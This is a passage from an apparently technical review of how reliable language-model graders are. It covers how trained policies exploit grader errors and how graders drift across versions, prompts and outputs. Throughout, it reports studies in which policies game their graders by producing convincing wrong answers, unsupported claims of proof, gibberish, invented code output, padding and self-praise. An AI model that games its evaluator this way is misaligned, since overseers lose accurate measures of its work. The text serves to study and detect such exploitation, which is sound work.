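A developer choosing a grader for training usually has only measurements taken before training, and the evidence on how well these predict exploitation is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues saw much less undeserved credit with the more accurate of their two graders, but Liu and colleagues found that graders with almost equal agreement could lead to very different policies. Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test because a program can check every answer throughout training and measure the grader's error.

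### Answers that became more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B grade its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems without a reference answer. The model wrote four answers to each problem and accepted or rejected each one. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely. The grader's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy, measured by an exact check hidden from the grader, stayed at about 20%.

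The grader had the ability to catch these errors, since the same model could solve 93% of the problems on its own. The new wrong answers also got past graders that weren't used in training. A Gemma model's false-positive rate rose from 76% to 92%, and a larger Qwen model's rose from 57% to 77%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the grader's overestimate hardly changed.

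The size of the overestimate depends on the policy as well as the grader:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (share of wrong answers × false-positive rate) − (share of correct answers × false-negative rate)

The grader's overestimate of accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning, accuracy started at 84%, and the overestimate after training was only 9 points. Zhou proposes a risk score, calculated by multiplying the share of wrong answers by the false-positive rate before training. This score ranked the tested settings by how inaccurate the grader's verdicts later became.

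Even this score can't predict the outcome of an individual run. Zhou trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts five times, changing only the random seed. The model's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. All five runs started with the same policy and grader, so no measurement taken before training could have distinguished them.

### Initial accuracy and depth of exploitation

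Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on scores from eight separate graders, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and stayed fixed during training. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and grader, with two to four runs each. The problems were again grade-school mathematics, and the graders saw no reference answers.

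Wang measured each grader's initial accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the grader scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A grader that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores correct answers higher has an AUC of 1. The depth of exploitation compares false-positive rates before and late in training:

depth = (later false-positive rate − initial false-positive rate) / (1 − initial false-positive rate)

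For example, the largest Qwen grader accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% later, so the depth was 0.31 / 0.84, or about 0.37. The table gives results for all seven graders paired with that policy, whose accuracy was 33% before training.

| Grader | Initial AUC | Depth | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47%, 58% | 33% |
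| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57%, 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60%, 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59%, 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 60%, 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 62%, 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68%, 100% | 9% |

Over all 12 pairings, AUC and depth had a rank correlation of −0.69, so policies tended to exploit the more accurate graders less deeply. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, so the relationship could be very strong or weak. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the pairings as independent although they share graders and policies. AUC separated the best grader from the worst ones, but two graders with an AUC of about 0.84 had depths of 0.67 and 0.82. AUC was worse at predicting when exploitation began, with a correlation of 0.51 and an interval that includes zero.

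No pairing raised average accuracy by more than four points at any checkpoint. To find out whether the graders were responsible, Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points in these control runs, so the graders probably held it back. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so its failure to improve under the graders isn't evidence against them. However, its accuracy fell steeply under the weaker graders and hardly fell in the control runs, which is evidence against those graders.

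Some researchers expect exploitation to depend on how far the policy's ability exceeds the grader's. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes the problem as worst when the grader is weaker than the policy, and reports that weakening the grader further led to faster exploitation. Wang's results suggest that the grader's own quality matters more. The smaller policy exploited the 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy exploited the 7-billion-parameter one, even though the 3-billion-parameter grader had the larger advantage over its policy. The twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one had a grader smaller than its policy.

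### Equal error rates, different outcomes

An average error rate is most informative when errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. Doing this 20% of the time lowered the final score by less than one point on average, although the interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average update keeps the right direction but has 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its normal strength. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no fixed mistake to exploit.

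They also replaced the tests with model graders that predicted their results. The policy's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The model-grader results come from single runs, and the graders differed in both the number and the kinds of errors they made.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a grader of arithmetic problems err in fixed ways. In one version, it accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When this was a polite opening word, the policy learned to begin with it, and accuracy levelled off below what training without the errors achieved. When it was the name of a programming language, the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A very low initial false-positive rate didn't rule out such a collapse.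 In another comparison, a grader whose errors were lopsided around the correct answer caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

It also matters whether the grader repeats a mistake across problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a grader that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but the average was 16% when all 64 shared the same one. The grader's false-positive rate was the same in both cases. Because the same parameters produce all the answers, a mistake accepted on only one problem is penalized on the others, while a shared mistake is rewarded on all of them. Results with the shared mistake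 varied widely between runs, and the share of wrong answers fell in five of the ten. In a further test, two corrections to the grader removed the same number of errors but led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in a real grader. It compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version fine-tuned to check mathematics answers against a reference answer. On difficult cases, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognized from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy trained against the fine-tuned grader learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, which the grader accepted, and accuracy then collapsed.

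The policy didn't exploit the original grader, even though that grader accepted more than 20% of symbols and gibberish in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. A later study tested a related explanation, that a policy rarely exploits errors it hardly ever triggers.

### Exposure

A policy can learn a bad habit from a grader only if it sometimes produces the bad pattern and the grader sometimes rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines these two conditions in a measure called exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples of a pattern in the first training step:

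exposure = answers per step × share of the starting policy's answers with the pattern × share of those that the grader accepts

One run with 256 answers per step had two main patterns. Answers that merely appealed to authority made up 2.13% of the starting policy's output, and the grader accepted 61% of them. Answers that claimed a proof without giving one made up 0.59%, and the grader accepted 90%.

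| Pattern | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 | 3.3 |
| Claim of a proof | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 | 1.4 |

An audit of the grader alone would have flagged claims of a proof, but exposure indicated appeals to authority. The policy exploited those appeals first, at step 60. The researchers had predicted step 82, with a range of 44 to 153.

The policy in these experiments was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the graders compared its answers with reference answers. The researchers tested each grader on 14 known patterns and sampled the policy 4,000 times to see how often it produced them. They counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all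 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

In the 24 runs used for the main comparison, the researchers also tested how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest. They used AUROC, the same statistic as Wang, but applied it to patterns instead of answers. The AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the grader's false-positive rate on each pattern, and 0.847 for how often the starting policy produced the pattern. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the false-positive rate, and adding the starting policy's frequency improved prediction further.

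As a predictor of exploitation, the grader's overall accuracy scored 0.379, worse than guessing. Accuracy is the same for all 14 patterns within a grader, so it can't predict which one a policy will exploit. It can only distinguish between graders, and this comparison had only four. The low score therefore doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general.

Huang and colleagues had compared two of the four graders, one a fine-tuned version of the other. The fine-tuned grader was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979, against 0.933 for the original), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in one. Each pair of runs began with the same policy, so the difference came from the graders. The fine-tuned grader accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

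Exposure also explains why a policy may not exploit a serious flaw. In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives further evidence that the starting policy matters. When exploits made up half of the accepted answers at the start, correctness fell as acceptance rose, but when they made up a tenth, correctness and acceptance both rose throughout the recorded period.

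### Hard problems and blocked patterns

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, policies did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. This is probably because GRPO compares answers within a group, so an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are accepted. On hard problems, graders accepted about a fifth of the early answers, which gave an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

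If the grader accepts a pattern less often than the policy's ordinary answers, training discourages the pattern on average, however common it is. A second score therefore uses the pattern's expected advantage instead of the false-positive rate. This change raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993.

They also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a fixed rule and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate in none. In the fourth, the pattern predicted from exposure was one that the grader accepted 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's ordinary answers, and the policy exploited a different one. Blocking the pattern that a policy had exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy exploited another pattern instead.

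Exposure describes the start of training, so it can't predict every later change. In six runs, a second pattern also met the threshold for exploitation, and each time the grader accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group follow one accepted pattern, another pattern gains an advantage only if the grader accepts it more often. The patterns a grader wrongly accepts most often may therefore matter more later in training, provided the policy still occasionally produces them.

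### Average accuracy and particular errors

The results for AUC and exposure are compatible because the policies exploited different kinds of error. Wang's policies mostly wrote fluent solutions that contained a mistake. Of 220 exploited answers that Wang examined, 127 first went wrong in setting up the problem and 54 in the arithmetic. Ordinary samples contain many such answers, so a grader's accuracy on those samples gives some indication of how deeply a policy can exploit it. The patterns in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* were hardly attempts at an answer. Ordinary samples contain almost none of them, so a grader can accept most of these patterns and still have an accuracy of 0.979.

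A developer can reduce this problem by testing a grader on deliberately bad answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) did this with explanations of automated access decisions, where a program could calculate exactly which reasons were relevant. The test texts included explanations padded with irrelevant reasons. One grader ranked the worse of two texts higher 21% of the time and tended to score explanations too high. A policy trained against it learned to pad its explanations, and their true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the grader's score reached 0.940.

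The tests before training, together with a short trial run, predicted which type of failure would follow. But the amount of damage varied between training setups, and five attempts to explain why were inconclusive. Such tests are therefore better for finding a dangerous error than for estimating how much damage it will do.

Calculating exposure also requires the developer to think of the pattern first. In the running example, blind-spot answers made up 1% of the original model's output and the grader always accepted them, so exposure was 2.56 with 256 answers per step. A sample of 4,000 answers would contain about 40 blind-spot answers, enough to estimate their frequency, but only if the developer knew to look for invented sources.

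The evidence for exposure is also rather artificial. Of 174,760 answers from the original policy, only 19 followed any of the 14 patterns, too few for exploitation to start within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in an earlier stage of training, replacing about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. Six further runs planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of examples, and in all six, exposure again predicted which one would be exploited first. But every run used the same small model on problems with whole-number answers. A larger model may find errors that nobody has listed, and open-ended writing allows many more kinds of error.

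### Biases planted in a rubric grader

The test environment CHERRL, introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extends this approach to open-ended answers. Its developers gave a rubric grader a known bias by adding a bonus to its score:

training score = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer shows the bias

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks with four biases, one per run. The biases favored particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the gap between the scores had passed a threshold and the bias was common among high-scoring answers. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they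 tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The bonus was always the same size, but the onset of exploitation ranged from step 68 to step 478. The researchers compared the onset step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a good answer showed the bias divided by the odds that a poor one did.

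| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy tended to discover a bias sooner if the favored feature already accompanied good answers. Training on the ordinary score would make such a feature more common even without the bonus. Six runs are too few to be sure of this, and the odds ratio comes from the start of training, so it could warn of exploitation early in a run but not predict it beforehand. In the two settings without exploitation, the researchers suspect that the favored behavior was too rare for the policy to find, which fits the results on exposure.

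A policy that has found a bias does not always exploit it heavily right away. Once exploitation began, most biases spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, but the format bias on instruction tasks spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the original model for each behavior, it produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three. A grader's error may therefore do little damage for a while if the policy can't reliably produce the behavior that triggers it.

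CHERRL's known onsets can also be used to test monitors. The researchers built an agent that read the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the ordinary scores or the planted biases. It compared early answers with later ones, looked for features that had become common and then narrowed down when the change began. With its best model, the agent found exploitation in all six runs and missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately found it in only three. Every run contained exploitation, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

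## Drift in graders, rating standards and graded systems

An agreement study can go out of date even if nobody trains or selects a system on the grader's scores. Suppose the developer in the running example uses the grader only to monitor a chatbot. In March the grader accepts 50% of the chatbot's answers, and in June it accepts 35%. The chatbot may have got worse, perhaps because the developer switched it to a newer model. The grader may also have changed, if the provider replaced its language model or a colleague edited its prompt or rubric. People's idea of a good answer can change too, which wouldn't affect the acceptance rate but would mean that the grader's verdicts no longer match what people want.

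### Variation between identical runs

Before looking for the cause of a change in scores, the developer needs to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Several recent measurements come from peer review, because the machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its submissions and their human reviews. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), language models each reviewed ten ICLR papers ten times. The standard deviation of scores for the same paper was about 0.5 rating points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

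*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a news article, describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. The headline is misleading, because 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores didn't change, and variation between runs of one model isn't drift. Requiring ten identical scores is also a strict test. If each run independently had a 94.4% chance of producing a paper's usual score, all ten would match for only 56% of papers.

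Even small variations in scores between runs can change a ranking considerably. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports three runs of GPT-4o-mini on the abstracts of 11,513 papers. The standard deviation of a paper's scores across runs averaged 0.23 points, but the rank correlation between runs was only 0.36, presumably because most papers scored nearly the same. On a smaller set, averaging up to five runs left kappa at about 0.05 for a fixed pass mark.

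A grader's average score can also stay stable while its individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged grader on the same Arena-Hard answers moved the overall score by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. These changes matter little for comparing two systems, but best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning depend on the individual verdicts.

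### A new version of the grader

Version changes can have much larger effects. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports ratings from 20 models that reviewed ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, using the same prompt and the conference's four-point scale. Ratings of 3 or 4 counted as accepting the paper. On a sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 82%, and the next four versions accepted 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%. Human reviewers gave an accepting rating 31% of the time, so the oldest version was far too lenient by their standard and the newest was too strict.

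Larger random samples confirmed the drop. Acceptance fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, and by 53 from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rerunning any one of these four models on the 24 papers changed its decision on at most five. But newer versions aren't always stricter. OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29% of papers in every generation, and acceptance rose slightly from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

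The rankings from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 were more consistent than their acceptance rates. On 57 papers, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points.

To find the source of the shift, Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each version rate both versions' critiques. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer version's lowered acceptance by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, averaged over the two versions' ratings. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6, and a third model judged that the papers supported most of the weaknesses in both sets. Much of the new strictness therefore came from raising more objections. Telling both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted didn't help and left a gap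 of 79 points between them.

An agreement coefficient may not reveal such a shift. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared successive models on 977 Brazilian practice essays that humans had scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Change of grader | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa with human scores | Pearson correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
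| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Correlation never changed by more than 0.03, and it rose slightly when the average score fell by 133 points. Kappa usually moved with the scores, but it did not reflect the 71-point fall between the Llama models, because their errors were similar in size and opposite in direction. The older model scored essays 30 points above the human average, and the newer one scored them 40 points below it.

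Developers can avoid some of these shifts by using one fixed model version, but only while the provider offers it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

### Three ways scores can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used models with downloadable parameters, so they could be sure that each version stayed fixed. They describe a grader's score as

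score = *g*(weighted sum of the grader's assessments + *b*)

Suppose a grader combines weighted assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty with a constant, *b*, and then uses a function, *g*, to convert the result to the rating scale. If a new version changes only *b*, every output's score moves in the same direction and the developer can correct the scores. If the weights change, some outputs change rank, and the developer can't calculate the new order from the old scores alone. If *g* becomes flat, different outputs get the same score and the developer should stop using the grader.

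The researchers tested three version changes on research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. They class this as mainly a change in *b*. Even so, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others, though some of that turnover would also occur between runs of the same version. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals chosen for the test, but not clearly stricter on the wider pool.

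Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so someone reading only its comments could have missed the problem. Rephrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and on code reviews the same model separated good work from bad normally. An agreement study of the code-review grader would not have revealed the problem with the proposals.

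### Edited prompts and longer rulesets

Small edits to a grader's prompt can also matter. Deleting the sentence in Guo's prompt that told the model neither to inflate nor to deflate its scores raised acceptance by 8 to 21 points for each of the four models tested. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, editing the criteria to put accuracy first had little effect on the overall score, but the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in an ordinary rerun.

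Adding rules can change how a grader applies the rules it already had. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) tested six models on 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The models judged 500 conversations against each rule separately and against all 57 together. Depending on the model, verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and in nearly all of these cases the model was more lenient when given all 57 rules.

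In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. All six models were also more lenient about a rule against pursuing unassigned goals when given the full set.

The researchers also counted how often the verdict on a whole ruleset contradicted the separate verdicts on its rules. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with 57 rules. Part of that increase may occur because every separate check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check had a 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation, 57 independent checks would flag 44% of harmless conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is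 better evidence of leniency. Neither comparison used human reference labels, so the separate verdicts could be too strict rather than the combined ones too lenient.

Requiring a written verdict on every rule reduced the contradictions for three models and increased them for two. Training Gemma 4 31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its contradiction rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions resolved the contradiction in about a fifth of conversations and introduced a new one in 4%. None of these remedies eliminated the contradictions, so a developer who validates a rubric with 10 criteria and later adds 20 more needs to recheck the original 10.

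### Outputs from newer systems

An unchanged grader may become less accurate when newer systems write the outputs, and the loss can be greater if those systems use the grader as a component. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss for systems that did not use the grader. They sampled 20 answers per olympiad-style mathematics problem from open models, classifying models that were right about 25% of the time as weak and those right about 45% of the time as strong.

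Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct one in both orders. The researchers trained three language models as judges, on either weak or strong models' answers. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates good judgments, direct preference optimization (DPO), which contrasts good judgments with bad ones, or both. Two of their measures are:

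FutureProof = weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers − its accuracy on weak answers

RefreshAdvantage = strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers − weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers

The table gives both in percentage points, calculated from the paper's accuracies on problems the judges hadn't seen in training. The last column compares the two judges on weak answers.

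| Judge | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | Strong-trained minus weak-trained, on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
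| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every weak-trained judge was less accurate on strong models' answers, and training on strong answers always helped. The reverse direction was easier. Strong-trained judges lost at most 3.3 points on weak answers compared with judges trained for them, and in three settings they did better. (The paper's abstract describes a consistent improvement with DPO, but its figures show a loss for Mistral 24B.)

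The FutureProof losses don't show that old training data was the cause. The same three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on strong answers before any training as judges. Their average loss was 3.5 points, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6. The losses probably occur because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. RefreshAdvantage is better evidence for retraining because it compares two judges on the same answers.

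New problems could affect a grader's accuracy more than new models do. The most accurate judge, a strong-trained Mistral 24B, scored 81.3% on new answers to problems from its training set and 71.1% on unfamiliar problems. An agreement study that reuses training problems could therefore overestimate a fine-tuned grader's accuracy on new ones.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

A grader's flags can also become less useful as the system it grades improves, because real failures become rarer. Suppose a grader catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. If 5% of outputs are failures, 84% of its flags are correct. If 0.1% of outputs are failures, only 9% of its flags are correct, even though the grader's error rates haven't changed.

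*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its graders check for failures such as false claims or mishandled safety concerns, and analysts review the flags. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from a six-month period, it did not confirm 94% of them. In a separate incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the products hadn't deteriorated.

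The team chose a model for each of 21 graders, rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear and serious problems count as failures, and had many of the graders judge an output up to five times, flagging it only if it failed every time. On 2,482 invented test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and precision rose from 0.6% (24 correct flags) to 48.9% (43 correct flags). The revised graders also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of deliberately severe failures.

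Requiring unanimity works well against random errors. If a grader wrongly flags an output 30% of the time, five independent runs will all flag it only 0.2% of the time. But the rule also lets more real failures through. If a single run catches a failure 90% of the time, a panel of five will miss it 41% of the time. The rule also doesn't help with mistakes that the grader makes in every run, which a vendor's upgrade may introduce.

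The size of the improvement is uncertain. The team tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases, and it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. Correct flags may have risen from 24 to 43 because the first check dismissed some real failures, or because stricter wording added to nine graders caught new ones. Of the 43, 30 were malformed or cut-off responses, so the precision figure is weak evidence about safety failures. Rohlfs and colleagues also didn't measure how many moderate failures the new graders miss.

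### A changed human standard

MagicSchool's new rubrics changed the standard as well as the graders. The original rubric for excessive praise failed any short passage with three phrases of praise. It flagged warm feedback that also gave students specific corrections, so the team rewrote it so that the count alone was not enough for a failure. Part of the drop in flags therefore comes from the new definition of failure.

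In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine developers who graded outputs while building automated graders. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues called this process criteria drift. A rubric written before anyone reads the outputs may therefore not express what its writer would want afterwards. Trained raters can drift too. Sunkavalli notes that education researchers have long documented drift among people who score essays.

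In the running example, suppose the raters later decide that a good answer must state its uncertainty, and relabel as bad 20 of the 90 good answers that the grader accepted. The grader and the answers are the same, but agreement falls from 90% to 80%, kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 25%. If the developer keeps the old labels, the reported kappa stays at 0.80 but measures agreement with a standard the raters no longer use.

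### Telling a changed grader from changed outputs

The developer whose acceptance rate fell from 50% to 35% can start by regrading the March answers with the June grader. Those answers are fixed, so if their scores change by more than the usual variation between runs, the grader has changed. If the grader again accepts 50% of them, the fall probably comes from the chatbot's new answers.

| Comparison | What a difference indicates |
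|---|---|
| The same grader on the same outputs, twice | Random variation between runs |
| Stored scores and current scores for a frozen set of outputs | A change in the grader's model, prompt or settings |
| The old and new prompts with one model version | An effect of the edit |
| Old and new human ratings of the frozen outputs | A change in the human standard |
| The grader's error rates on old and new outputs, with current human ratings of both | A change in the kinds of output |

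A small frozen set is enough to detect a large shift. Sunkavalli estimates that comparing two versions on the same 20 essays would detect four of the five changes in the table above at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would take about 100 essays. Correcting the graders with human scores for 100 essays was enough to remove the 133-point shift on average, but they remained inaccurate on individual essays. Across all 12 graders, the correction reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points.

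Comparing averages would miss some of the changes that Zhang and Yang found. Their audit takes about 200 grader calls. It checks first whether scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking of outputs has changed more than it does between runs of the same version, and finally whether the average has changed. The thresholds are provisional because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing some of the data and have tested them on only two later pairs of models.

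*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) extends the frozen set to continuous monitoring. At regular intervals, the current grader rescores a random item from the frozen set, whose human labels stay fixed, while a separate test monitors the scores of new outputs. If the frozen set triggers an alarm before the new outputs do, or within a specified period afterwards, the method attributes the drift to the grader. If only the new outputs trigger an alarm, it attributes the drift to the graded system.

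Li tested the method by switching the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it detected a grader change in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Li's test limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the developer checks. But when the grader and the system change together, the method attributes the change to the grader, so a real decline in the system can go unnoticed.

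A frozen set can also miss a change in the grader that affects only kinds of output the set doesn't contain. A new version might grade the March answers exactly as before but be far more lenient towards invented sources, which hardly any of those answers cite. If the grader hasn't changed, the lower acceptance rate in June could mean that the chatbot's answers are worse or that the grader wrongly rejects a new style of good answer. The developer needs human ratings of the June answers to find out which.

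## Repeating the agreement study on current outputs

A frozen set contains only old outputs, so a developer needs human ratings of current outputs to check whether a grader's error rates still hold. Dietz reached the same conclusion for search engines. Revalidation repeats the agreement study with the current grader and system. It works only if the sample contains enough of the right outputs and the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

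### The procedure

A developer can organize revalidation in six steps:

1. List the events that trigger it. These include a change to the grader's model, prompt or rubric, a new version of the graded system, a new kind of user request, and set points during any training or search that uses the grader's scores.
2. Write down a rule for withdrawing the grader before anyone sees the new ratings.
3. Draw a random sample of current outputs and an extra sample of those with the highest grader scores.
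4. Have people rate both samples without seeing the grader's scores, and mix in some outputs from the previous study.
5. Calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates separately.
6. Apply the rule.

The extra sample is useful because selection and training both favor high scores, so outputs that exploit the grader are concentrated among its highest scores. Raters who know the grader's score may shift their ratings towards it, which would raise agreement without improving the grader. The older outputs show whether the raters' own standard has changed.

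Separate error rates for good and bad work matter because many graders are much better at recognizing good work than bad. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, tested how well 14 language models checked feedback. They recognized more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback were valid, a model with these rates would agree with the labels 89% of the time while accepting three quarters of the invalid feedback.

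### How many outputs to rate

The number of ratings needed to estimate an error rate to within a given margin, with 95% confidence, is approximately

number of outputs = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

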